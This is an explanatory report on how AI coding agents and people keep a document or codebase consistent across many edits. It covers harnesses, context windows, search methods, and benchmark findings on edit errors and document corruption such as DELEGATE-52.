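# How people and AI models keep a large document or codebase consistent over many edits

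## What has to stay consistent, and how it comes apart

A large piece of written work is consistent when its parts agree with one another and with what the people responsible for it have decided. This report calls such a work an "artifact", which may be a codebase (a program's source files), a long report, a spreadsheet, or a project folder that mixes all of these. Inconsistencies arise easily because the same fact usually appears in several places, and whoever changes it in one has to know about the others. Writers and programmers had this problem long before AI models could write. Now models make many of the changes too, over dozens or hundreds of requests, with only part of the artifact in view and no memory of last week's work.

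In an invented example, a company runs a web service and deletes its users' activity logs after 30 days. That number appears in four files in one project folder. The privacy policy contains the sentence "We delete activity logs after 30 days." A configuration file, which the deletion program loads every night, has the line `retention_days: 30`. A test, a small program that developers run after a change to check that the software still works, fails unless that setting equals 30. The customer help page has the period in words, "thirty days". Two editors work on the folder, the company's compliance officer and an AI agent.

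### One edit, step by step

Suppose the company moves to 45 days, and the officer types, "Change the log retention setting to 45 days." Her message goes first to a harness, the program that supplies a language model's tools, assembles the text it receives and applies its edits. The model needs a harness because it only takes in and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, are both harnesses. Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), a report on the open-source coding tool OpenDev, lists enforcing safety limits and saving the state of the work as further functions of a harness. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a harness, calling tools until the job is done.

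*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how Codex handles a request of this kind. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working folder and, at the end, the officer's sentence. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word. This is a rule of thumb, because models divide text differently. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

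The model first outputs a tool call, a short structured request for the harness to read the configuration file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The prompt now includes the line to change, so the model issues a second call, to edit it. In Claude Code, that call contains the old string `retention_days: 30` and the new string `retention_days: 45`, and the harness replaces the first with the second.

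Before replacing a string, the editing tool makes some checks, which Anthropic lists in its documentation. The old string must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the model has asked to replace every occurrence. Older Claude models must also have read the file earlier in the conversation; newer ones can sometimes skip that step. If the old string does not match, the file stays unchanged and the model has to read it again. These checks ensure that the right characters change in the right place, but comparing strings cannot show whether 45 is the right number or whether other files should change too.

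A careful agent now runs the tests. One fails because it compares the setting with 30, so the model reads the test, changes the 30 to 45 and runs it again, and it passes. The model then sends a reply with no tool call, such as "Retention is now 45 days and all tests pass", and the harness returns control to the officer. Everything from her message to that reply is one turn. Bolin says a turn could include hundreds of tool calls. A session is a series of turns that share one conversation history. In its developer kit, however, Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn, so this small job could count as many as seven.

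The agent's reply is accurate. The policy and the help page still give 30 days.

### Why the model has no lasting memory of the folder

A model doesn't come to know a folder by doing a job like this, the way a new employee would after a week. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* traces everything a model can draw on to two sources: its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the text in its current context. Editing the company's files doesn't change the weights, so the edit exists only on disk and in the conversation.

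Within a session, a model appears to remember earlier steps because the harness resends the full conversation with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's model interface as stateless by default, which makes this resending necessary. An option in beta lets the server hold the conversation, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request. Codex also resends everything, and Bolin concedes that the total traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the history ends at 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about 5 million in total. Providers keep the cost down by reusing computation from the previous request, which works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one.

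That saving gives harness builders a reason to add new information at the end of the history and leave earlier text alone. Bolin describes Codex doing this when a setting such as the working folder changes mid-conversation. A file's old contents therefore tend to stay in the history after the file has changed. After the agent's edit, the context contains the line with 30 from the first reading and, further down, the edit call with 45. The model has to work out from the order of events which value is current.

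The history also has to fit in the context window, which is all the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the size as one million tokens for the company's current models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic compares this to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Besides the officer's messages, the window has to hold standing instructions, tool definitions, every file the agent has opened and the output of every command. Accuracy and recall also fall as the token count rises. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction, and details from early in the conversation can be lost.

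Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a new session starts with a fresh context window and none of the earlier conversation. Only what a person or program saved to a file carries over. The model can reread the document or codebase, and at the start of every session the harness loads an instruction file, a page of project rules with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Claude Code also lets the model keep notes for itself, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever limit comes first. A user can reopen an old session because the harness keeps a transcript on disk. Google Research's *The sleep framework* is one recent proposal for letting models keep learning after training, but today's coding agents depend on text that the harness puts back into the context.

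### The same work in several versions

So the retention period can exist in the model's context as well as in the four files. The files on disk are authoritative in one sense, since the deletion program runs on one of them and customers read two others. The context holds a copy of whichever parts the agent has opened, as they were when it read them. If the officer later changes one of those files in her own editor, the copy in the context stays the same. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when this happens, but the model still has to read the file again to find out what changed.

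The officer also has her own version, made up of what she remembers from the last time she read the files and what the agent has told her since. After the edit above, she may well believe that the company's retention period is 45 days everywhere, because the only report she received mentioned 45 days and passing tests.

A document must also stay consistent with past decisions and the reasons for them, which may not be written down anywhere. Suppose the company considered 90 days before settling on 45. The support staff wanted 90 so that they could look into old complaints, but the company refused because its contract with a hospital caps storage at 60 days. The contract is in a lawyer's mailbox, and the only trace of the discussion in the project folder is the number 45. In *Everything the model forgets between sessions* (Leth, 2026), a developer who builds apps with Claude Code writes that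 code "records what was decided without recording that a decision happened at all".

Leth sees the same problem with postponed work, because after a couple of weeks a job that someone deferred on purpose looks exactly like one that everybody forgot. The officer may have left "thirty days" on the help page deliberately, because the translators are due to revise the page next month, or nobody may have thought of it. An agent or a new colleague who opens the folder tomorrow won't be able to tell which from those two words.

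Each of these versions can gradually diverge from the others, which is usually called drift. The term covers both an artifact departing from what people decided and a model's picture of the artifact going out of date.

### Five failures, and why nobody notices them

A silent error is a wrong or missing change that triggers no warning when it happens. The example folder has few checks. The harness compares strings before it applies an edit, the test compares one setting with one number, and the officer glances over the results. The following failures get past all of them.

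An edit can damage text that nobody asked to change. The officer asks the agent to put the new figure, 45, into the privacy policy. Instead of changing one number, the model replaces the whole paragraph, and the next sentence changes from "We may keep logs longer if a court orders it" to "We may keep logs longer if necessary", which is a much broader permission. No test covers the policy, the new sentence is good English, and the officer looks for the 45 and finds it. A diff, which lists the differences between two versions of a file, would show both changes, but she would notice the second only if she read past the one she expected.

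An edit can leave *a dependent passage unchanged*, as has already happened on the help page. Propagation means updating every part of the artifact that depends on a change, but here the change reached only the two files that the test connects. A search for "30" would not have found the page either, because its author spelled the number out. The passing test makes matters worse by giving the officer a reason to think the job is finished.

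*An edit based on an outdated reading.* While the agent is working, the officer adds a rule to the policy that logs from closed accounts are now deleted after seven days. The agent read the policy an hour earlier, so it writes a help page paragraph telling customers that the company keeps all logs for 45 days. Text in the context that no longer matches its file is a stale observation, and it looks the same as current text. The string check does not catch the error because the agent is editing the help page, which has not changed.

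*A forgotten decision.* Some months later, a support manager opens a new session and asks the agent to keep logs long enough to investigate last quarter's complaints. The agent sets the period to 90 days and updates all four files. The files agree and the tests pass, but the new period breaches the company's contract with the hospital. Leth had a milder case with a food-journal app. He had banned a word from its interface because it implied more certainty than the app could provide, and had replaced it everywhere, but he never wrote the rule down. A few weeks later, a session with no record of the ban used the word in new text. Leth points out that it is easy to deal with a model that disputes a decision, because the disagreement is visible, while a model with no record of the decision produces sensible work that looks like any other.

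*A structure that grows harder to change.* Over the following year, people ask the agent for a shorter retention period for trial accounts, a reminder e-mail before deletion, and an export for one large customer. Each time, the agent writes the number of days directly into the new code instead of having the code read it from the configuration file. Each addition works on the day it goes in and satisfies the person who asked for it. The problem appears only when someone next needs to change the retention period and finds it in eleven places, two of them with exceptions that nobody can explain.

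## Choosing what the model reads before it edits

An agent that has to change the retention period in eleven places needs all eleven in its context at some point. The harness can load the whole artifact at the start. It can load a map, such as a list of file names or a document's headings, and let the model open whatever looks relevant. Or it can load nothing and leave the agent to search. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built all three options into *LoCoBench-Agent*, a benchmark for coding agents. They ran 90% of their evaluations from a map that contained the project's README file, listed its file names and identified the files where the program starts. They considered loading everything workable only for projects under 100,000 tokens.

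### What fits in the window

Published conversions from lines of code to tokens differ by a factor of ten. Google's marketing for Gemini 1.5 Pro equated a million tokens with "over 30K lines of code", or about 33 tokens a line (reproduced in Breunig, 2026, *The State of Context Engineering*). Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* equates 30,000 lines with 100,000 tokens, or about 3 tokens a line.

The budget below covers a codebase of 50,000 lines and a 300-page report of 120,000 words, for a model with a window of one million tokens. It assumes 10 tokens a line. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's longest reply as 128,000 tokens, so the budget reserves that much. The figures for instructions, earlier turns and tool output are guesses for a session that has run for a few hours.

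| Tokens taken up by | Codebase | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, project rules, tool descriptions | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Earlier requests, replies and edits | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tool output, such as search results and test logs | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Room for the next reply | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| The whole artifact | 500,000 | 160,000 |
| Left over | 122,000 | 562,000 |

The report fits comfortably. The codebase fits too, but it leaves less space than tool output has already used. The same codebase would be about 1.7 million tokens at Google's rate, which would not fit, and about 170,000 at Salesforce's. Anyone who plans to load a whole codebase should count its tokens first. Harness builders can also reduce the fixed token overhead. Bui's OpenDev, for instance, loads the descriptions of external tools only when the agent needs them.

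Price is a weaker reason to read selectively than it used to be, and accuracy is a better one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists $8 per million input tokens, so sending the codebase once would cost $4. With the listed 98% discount for cached text, each further request would add about 8 cents for the codebase. Searching also costs money. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.1-codex had to locate the code behind reported bugs but not fix it. It used 406,000 input tokens per task on one benchmark and 567,000 on a harder one, though these totals probably count the resent conversation history many times.

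### Finding one fact and connecting many

Models don't use all parts of a long text equally well. The best-known early evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study of GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and other models. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy in that study was highest when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end of the input, and fell by more than 30% when it came in the middle. Later studies found a more general decline as inputs grow, now called context rot. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, traces the name to a study of 18 models by Hong and colleagues. Liu also cites NoLiMa, a test in which accuracy fell faster when the question and the relevant passage had no words in common. The help page's "thirty days" is a small example of this.

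The decline was still easy to measure in early 2026. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models answering questions about documents. As the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy, and only one model lost none. Many models also made up answers more often when asked about things the documents never mention. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 42% of cases at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

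The strongest models have since become very good at finding a particular passage. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes OpenAI's eight-needle test, in which a model must find a specified item, such as the fifth, among several requests and responses in the same format scattered through a long text. In June 2026 the coding-tool vendor CodingFleet listed scores at a million tokens of 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, Simon Willison reported 96.3% for OpenAI's Astra at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 100% at half those lengths.

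Connecting many scattered facts remains harder. GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the prompt with a long list of links between named points. The model must find the points that link directly to a given one or, in a harder task, start at one point and follow the links outward step by step. According to results the website Agentpedia collected from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the easier task and 79.4 on the harder one at a million tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the harder task. The older Opus 4.8 dropped from 85.9 to 68.1 on that task between the same two lengths.

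Editing involves both kinds of question. Finding which functions call a given function resembles the easier GraphWalks question, and working out what else will change if those callers behave differently resembles the harder one. A model with the whole codebase in its context may list every direct caller correctly and still miss effects two steps further on.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studies four flagship models on long research tasks in which the context kept growing. The models often gave up or gave a hesitant wrong answer long before they filled the context window.

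### Which extra text does the harm

Liu tested whether length itself makes models less accurate, using five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu surrounded the statement with up to 32,000 tokens of other text. When that text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered correctly 96% to 100% of the time. When the text was more statements about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

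The likely reason lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens as it produces the next one. In simplified form, the share of attention that goes to the right statement is

w = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + …)

where s is the score for that statement and r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores for everything else. A thousand irrelevant words have low scores and add little to the denominator, whereas a handful of close copies can halve w. Liu measured this share in 126,473 trials. Depending on the model, its logarithm explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the model did, and the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

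The test itself causes part of the drop. If two statements give the river different codes and nothing marks either as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. In an editing session, the latest value is usually correct, so the model doesn't have to guess. But Liu also cites research on that situation, in which models retrieved the latest value less reliably as earlier values accumulated. An agent that has read the same configuration file five times, before and after several changes, has accumulated earlier values in its context in the same way.

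Length can also hurt performance. On a multiple-choice exam, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same Qwen model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by less than two points.

### Searching by text and by meaning

Most coding agents navigate a codebase with text search, typically using a program called grep or a faster equivalent. The agent chooses a word or pattern, and the harness searches the files and returns the matching lines. The agent then opens the files that look relevant, finds new names in them and searches again. This requires no preparation, and the results always reflect the current files.

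But grep matches characters, not meaning. In the example folder, a search for `retention_days` finds the configuration file and the test that reads it, but misses the privacy policy and the help page. A search for "30" finds the policy, along with every other 30 in the project. Lin and colleagues found that coding agents using text search sometimes stopped at a line that calls a function and never reached the function that needed fixing.

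Embedding retrieval searches by meaning. A program cuts every file into chunks, and an encoder model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent submits a question, the same encoder turns it into a vector, and the harness returns the chunks with the closest vectors. A search for "How long do we keep logs?" could therefore return a chunk that says "thirty days".

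*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with this method. Cutting files into passages can split a function in two or separate it from its class. A large codebase has many similarly worded passages, so the search may return the wrong ones instead of the right one. The search is also bad at following an exact name from file to file, because the index only measures similarity. Someone has to re-encode each file after it changes, or the search will return old text.

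Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues then compared the two methods on 720 questions about 15 Python projects, using three Gemini models and Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Embedding retrieval got 65.2% right, while text search got 46.2% and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. The gap was 5.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 49.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. It narrowed in larger projects, but embeddings still scored 13.7 points higher on a 100-point quality scale in the largest, which had 861,000 lines.

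However, the two sides differed in more than their search method. On the text-search side, a planning agent delegated the searching to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window, and received only a condensed result. Claude Code and Codex use similar arrangements to keep raw search output out of the main context. In the experiment, 41.8% of the text-search side's failures occurred at the hand-off between the two agents, usually ending in a confident wrong answer. The result is therefore at least as much evidence about the risk of passing summaries between agents as it is about grep.

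Other comparisons have had different results. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues cite SWE-Explore, where agents exploring the files did better than conventional retrieval at finding the lines to change, and *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), where text search matched or beat vector retrieval on records of past conversations. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) reports that small models trained for the job picked the right files more accurately at every stage of training when they searched by meaning, but suggests that exact matching may still help to tell specific symbols apart within a file. An agent can use both, searching by meaning to find the file and by exact name to find the line.

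### Maps, language servers and outlines

A symbol map lists a codebase's files, classes and functions, and a call graph adds which functions call which. A program can build both by analysing the source code without running it. Lin and colleagues used 274 bug reports to compare LocAgent, which navigates by such a graph, with Codex, which used plain text search. Both used the same model. In 83.2% of cases, Codex's first five guesses included every function that needed changing, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent.

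They then gave Codex the map as well, by inserting comments such as "used by: fetch, lang_stats, update_catalogs" above each function. Codex's score rose by 2.2 points and the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks fell by roughly half, while input tokens increased by about 10%. The comments also helped with repairs. On 80 tasks from a second benchmark, for which searches with and without the comments had produced different results, a separate agent fixed 48 bugs using the results from searches with comments and 38 using the results from searches without them.

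Adding links for settings and data that pass between functions raised token use to 30% above plain search without finding any more functions across the 274 reports. It did help in a few cases where a value passed through several steps, as a retention period might. Maps of this kind also leave out links that the program makes only while running, which analysis of the source code can't confirm.

Language servers, the programs behind an editor's "go to definition" and "find references" commands, look up such links on request. Unlike grep, they can tell apart two functions with the same name. But they only work with the programming languages they were built for, so a list of references to a setting would not include a sentence in the privacy policy. Agents may also leave such tools unused. When Lin and colleagues offered an agent an optional call-graph tool in a trial on 20 tasks, it mostly kept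 using grep, so they put the map in the files instead.

For a long report, the equivalent of a symbol map is an outline with the headings and perhaps a summary of each section. The agent reads the outline and opens the sections it needs. When space runs short, the harness in LoCoBench-Agent similarly cuts code files down to function signatures and documents to headings and key points, and it restores the full text if the agent asks for it.

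An outline is quick to read and shows the agent how the report is organised, but it omits most of the individual facts. The agent can't tell from the heading "Customer support" that the section mentions thirty days, and a summary may well leave that out. When an edit changes one figure throughout a report, searching the full text is safer than relying on the outline. The comparisons above used code or conversation records, so they don't show how well either method works on long reports.

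### What LoCoBench-Agent measured

The main result of LoCoBench-Agent is surprising given the earlier evidence of decline. Average comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 from the smallest projects, at 10,000 tokens, to the largest, at a million. Qiu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8,000 coding scenarios of up to 50 turns each. They concluded that agents cope remarkably well with long contexts.

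The experiment doesn't really test that. Most runs began from the map, and the harness started shortening unused files once the context was 40% full, so the models never had to work with a million tokens in context. The sizes are also doubtful. The largest project has about 41,000 lines, so it would reach a million tokens only at 24 tokens a line, about seven times Salesforce's own rate. The projects are also artificial, since Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated all 1,000 codebases for an earlier benchmark, *LoCoBench*.

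None of the benchmark's nine measures checks that the finished code works, so the scores have little to do with whether the agent did the job. "Comprehension" averages five measures, including how many different tools the agent used, how consistently it named things and whether its imports pointed to real files. Another of the five, how consistently the agent referred back to earlier turns, was low for every model, at 0.32 to 0.37. The flat scores do suggest an agent that searches for its own material can keep up similar habits in small and larger projects.

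### Reaching the right code and still failing

An agent that finds the right code can still edit it wrongly. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 16,758 logs of agents trying to fix reported bugs, with seven models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families and three harnesses. They compared the files each agent opened, and the functions it read and edited, with those in the accepted fix. In 60% to 69% of failed attempts by the five stronger models in two of the harnesses, the agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch.

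An agent counted as having reached the right code if it reached at least half of the functions that the accepted fix changed. If the fix changed two functions, an agent that edited one and missed the other could still count. Some of these failures may therefore have happened because the agent didn't find all the code it needed to change.

The team calls the largest group of them "coherence collapse", in which the agent reached the right code, then abandoned or overwrote its progress. This group made up 39.7% of the 914 that the team classified on its main benchmark. Usually the agent had edited the correct file at least three times, and none of those edits survived into the final patch. In 97 cases it had written something close to the accepted fix and later spoiled it. Five of those earlier versions matched the accepted fix exactly, and all five passed the full set of tests when the researchers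 resubmitted them.

Agents made repeated, fruitless edits more often in long runs, but they were just as likely to spoil a nearly correct fix in short runs, so a crowded context does not explain the spoiled fixes. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes a related behavior, in which an agent points out a conflict in its own reasoning and then continues without resolving it.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much choosing files better could help. They had the harness tell GPT-5 whenever it opened a file that the accepted fix would change. Its success rate rose by a useful 4.6 points, from 66.0%, but most of the failures remained.

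The share of failures caused by reading too little depends on the codebase. On PolyBench, which adds Java, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, 60% of GPT-5's failures came from not reading enough of the right files or functions, compared with 11% on the Python-only benchmark. Newer models fail much less often, and their remaining failures may have a different mix of causes. The website jc-aiwiki lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% on the Python benchmark in June 2026.

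### How much to read

Agents already read much more than they change. In the logs that Kim and colleagues studied, agents looked at 8 to 12 times as many files as the accepted fix changed, and 17 to 25 times as many functions. Some of that reading is necessary, because an agent may have to open a file to learn that the file doesn't need changing. In LoCoBench-Agent, models that read widely scored 1% to 2% higher on comprehension than those that searched by meaning first and opened only a few files, but 5% to 6% lower on efficiency.

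When edits must stay consistent, reading too little is usually worse than reading too much, because an agent that misses a relevant passage leaves an error that nothing flags. The harm from reading more depends on what the extra text contains. Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving conflicting statements before shortening anything. In DELEGATE-52, a test of repeated document editing described in the next section, unrelated files left in the context made the damage worse.

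In the example folder, an agent could search for `retention_days`, "30" and "thirty", ask the index how long the company keeps logs, and then read all four files in full. That would take a few thousand tokens. If the folder also held three old drafts of the privacy policy, with retention periods of 14, 60 and 90 days, they would probably do more harm in the context than thousands of lines of unrelated code.

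## How much damage repeated edits do

An agent that has read the right files can still damage other parts of them when it makes a change. In the example folder, a model that only had to insert "45" into the privacy policy also loosened the next sentence. Such mistakes may be rare in any one edit, but a document or codebase goes through dozens of edits, and each starts from the result of the earlier ones.

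In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research published *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which measured how this damage builds up in 19 models using their DELEGATE-52 benchmark. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits. What that figure means depends heavily on how the test works.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

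DELEGATE-52 covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, Python programs, subtitles, recipes, crystal structures and fiction. It has 310 work environments, about six for each kind. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of other files on the same subject that the tasks don't require.

One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model must split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then follow a second instruction to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. If the model does both perfectly, it ends up with the original ledger. Other tasks on the same ledger involve converting the amounts to euros and back, or rewriting the entries in another accounting format and back.

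The benchmark's 2,125 tasks are reversible so that nobody has to write out the correct answers by hand to grade a model's work. When a model splits the ledger and then reverses the split, the correct result is the original ledger. If the model drops a payment or changes an amount in either step, the result will differ from the original, unless errors in the two steps cancel out. Some tasks would normally destroy information, such as the order of a document's sections, so their instructions require the model to save that information in a separate file.

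A run chains ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. Each trip starts with the ledger produced by the previous one and uses a different task, though most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so some repeat towards the end. Every edit is a new session in which the model receives only the current files and one instruction, so it has no access to the original document after the first edit.

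The reconstruction score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

where s is the original document, ŝ_{k/2} is the version that comes back after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, which the results give as a percentage. RS@20 therefore compares the original with the version after ten round trips.

A model could get a perfect score by returning the file unchanged every time. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and it judged that the models had carried out all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% they had carried out only part. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

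### Comparing two versions of a document

Each kind of document has its own similarity measure. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't. The researchers also required that deleting a given fraction of a document's parts lower its score by at least that fraction.

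A score of 75 therefore means that a quarter of the weighted content is missing or wrong. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong, or that the model fails a quarter of the time. IT Brew, a trade publication, mistook the score for a failure rate when it reported that top models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time".

Writing 52 separate measures was a lot of work, so the team checked whether a general-purpose one would have done as well. They compared their custom scores with those from several standard methods on 9,851 returned documents. The best method was asking GPT 5.4 to rate how close two versions were in meaning. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the custom scores overall. When the two versions were within 20% of each other in length, the correlation was only 0.47, which leaves more than three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

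Methods that count shared characters or words penalised harmless formatting changes, while embeddings and model judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The second mistake is more dangerous for anyone who asks a model whether an edited document still matches the old one. However, the comparison treats the custom scores as correct, so any fault in a custom program would count against the judge.

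### What was left after 20 edits

The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
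| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The average loss across all 19 models was about half, but losses fell steeply between older and newer models. The version of GPT 4o tested dates from November 2024, only 16 months before GPT 5.4 in March 2026.

Results also varied widely between kinds of document. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python was the only domain where most models reached that level, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. In about 80% of the combinations of model and domain, the score fell by at least 20 points.

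The team looked at single round trips by GPT 5.2 to find out what makes a document hard to preserve. The model averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files and 89.9 on everyday documents. Scores were higher for repetitive text and lower for ordinary prose, but each by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, scored lower than tasks that change short strings of text, but these correlations were all below 0.1, so the type of task explains very little by itself. The number of operations made more difference, as the average fell from 94.0 for tasks that needed one operation to 82.6 for tasks that needed five.

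In the example folder, the configuration file is the kind of text that models preserve well, while the privacy policy and help page are ordinary prose.

### A few bad round trips

Average scores decline smoothly, but most of the loss in individual runs comes from large drops. Many round trips return the document almost intact, and then one lowers the score by 10 to 30 points or more. Drops of at least 10 points account for 81% of the losses for GPT 5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% for GPT 5 Nano, the weakest model.

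Better models mostly have fewer of these large drops, and have them later. Every model loses about 3 to 8 points per run to smaller drops, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5 Nano are both near the bottom of that range. The large drops therefore account for nearly all of the difference between models. This doesn't prove that weak models make small errors as rarely as strong ones, because the weak models had less content left to lose.

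Some of the damage is also temporary. GPT 5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but it finished only 28.5 points below a perfect score, so it must have regained about 4 points on later trips.

As models improve, more of the damage also comes from corruption and less from deletion. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the items in each document. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80, deletion accounts for 5 of the 20 lost points and corruption for the other 15. In the 38 domains where this method worked, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. A second analysis labelled individual failures by type and found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% to 43% of failures.

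Missing text is fairly easy to notice because the file gets shorter. A data scientist interviewed by IT Brew recommends word-count checks on documents that shouldn't change. This would have caught much of GPT 4o's damage, but it would miss a changed amount in a ledger with the right number of entries.

### Why one round trip is a bad forecast

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after its first round trip. If it had kept the same share of the remainder on every later trip, the score after ten would have been

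0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

or about 56%. The observed score was 71.5%. The loss shrank from 5.7% on the first trip to 4.0% of the remaining score on the fourth and 0.8% on the tenth.

Repeated tasks partly explain why the loss shrinks over successive round trips. In a side experiment with one environment per domain, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after making the same round trip ten times, and 66.9 when the tasks varied. But the loss had already shrunk by the fourth trip, before any task had repeated.

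Another likely reason is that some documents are much more fragile than others. If a third of them lost 17.1% of their remaining content on every trip and the rest lost nothing, an average of 94.3% would remain after one trip, 79.7% after five and 71.8% after ten, which is very close to GPT 5.4's scores. In this invented example, the average loss per trip shrinks because the fragile documents have less left to lose, even though the model gets no better at editing.

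Over longer runs, scores keep falling instead of leveling off at 67% as they would in the example. Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 edits by repeating the same tasks. GPT 5.4 fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100, and GPT 4.1 fell from 49.3% to 33.3%. So the sturdier documents also fail eventually, but more slowly. At a constant rate of decline, GPT 5.4 would have been at about 5% after 100 edits.

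A short test can therefore lead people to expect too much damage if they assume the first loss repeats with every edit, or too little if they take 94.3% as a measure of the model's reliability. It may also rank models in the wrong order. GPT 5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 after two edits but finished almost 16 points behind it. Averages are also a poor guide to what will happen to a particular document, which may come through 20 edits unharmed or lose a third of its content in one.

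### Longer documents and extra files

Document size matters more as edits accumulate. Laban and colleagues took five documents made up of lists, such as a calendar and a playlist, and cut each to six lengths between about 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. GPT 5.4 then performed the same tasks at every length, with no extra files. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on the shortest versions and 59.9 on the longest. The team estimated that each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten.

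The early scores are noisy because there were only five documents at each length. The 6,000-token versions scored 98.7 after the first trip, higher than the shortest ones, and finished at 72.3. The longest documents tested are also short compared with those in real projects. The 300-page report in the earlier token budget is about 16 times as long, and the same slope may not continue that far.

The main experiment gave models extra files that no task needed, and these lowered their scores. For the Hack Club ledger, these files included a list of account codes and the organisation's reimbursement policy. Removing such files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 after ten, to 77.8. GPT 5.2 gained 8.4 points and GPT 4.1 gained 2.8. Leaving irrelevant files out of the context therefore helps more in a long job than a short test would suggest.

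The team also ran a small version of the test with six photographs and nine image-editing models. After 20 edits, the best model scored 30.4 on a different measure of similarity. The pictures in a project folder may therefore need more protection than the text.

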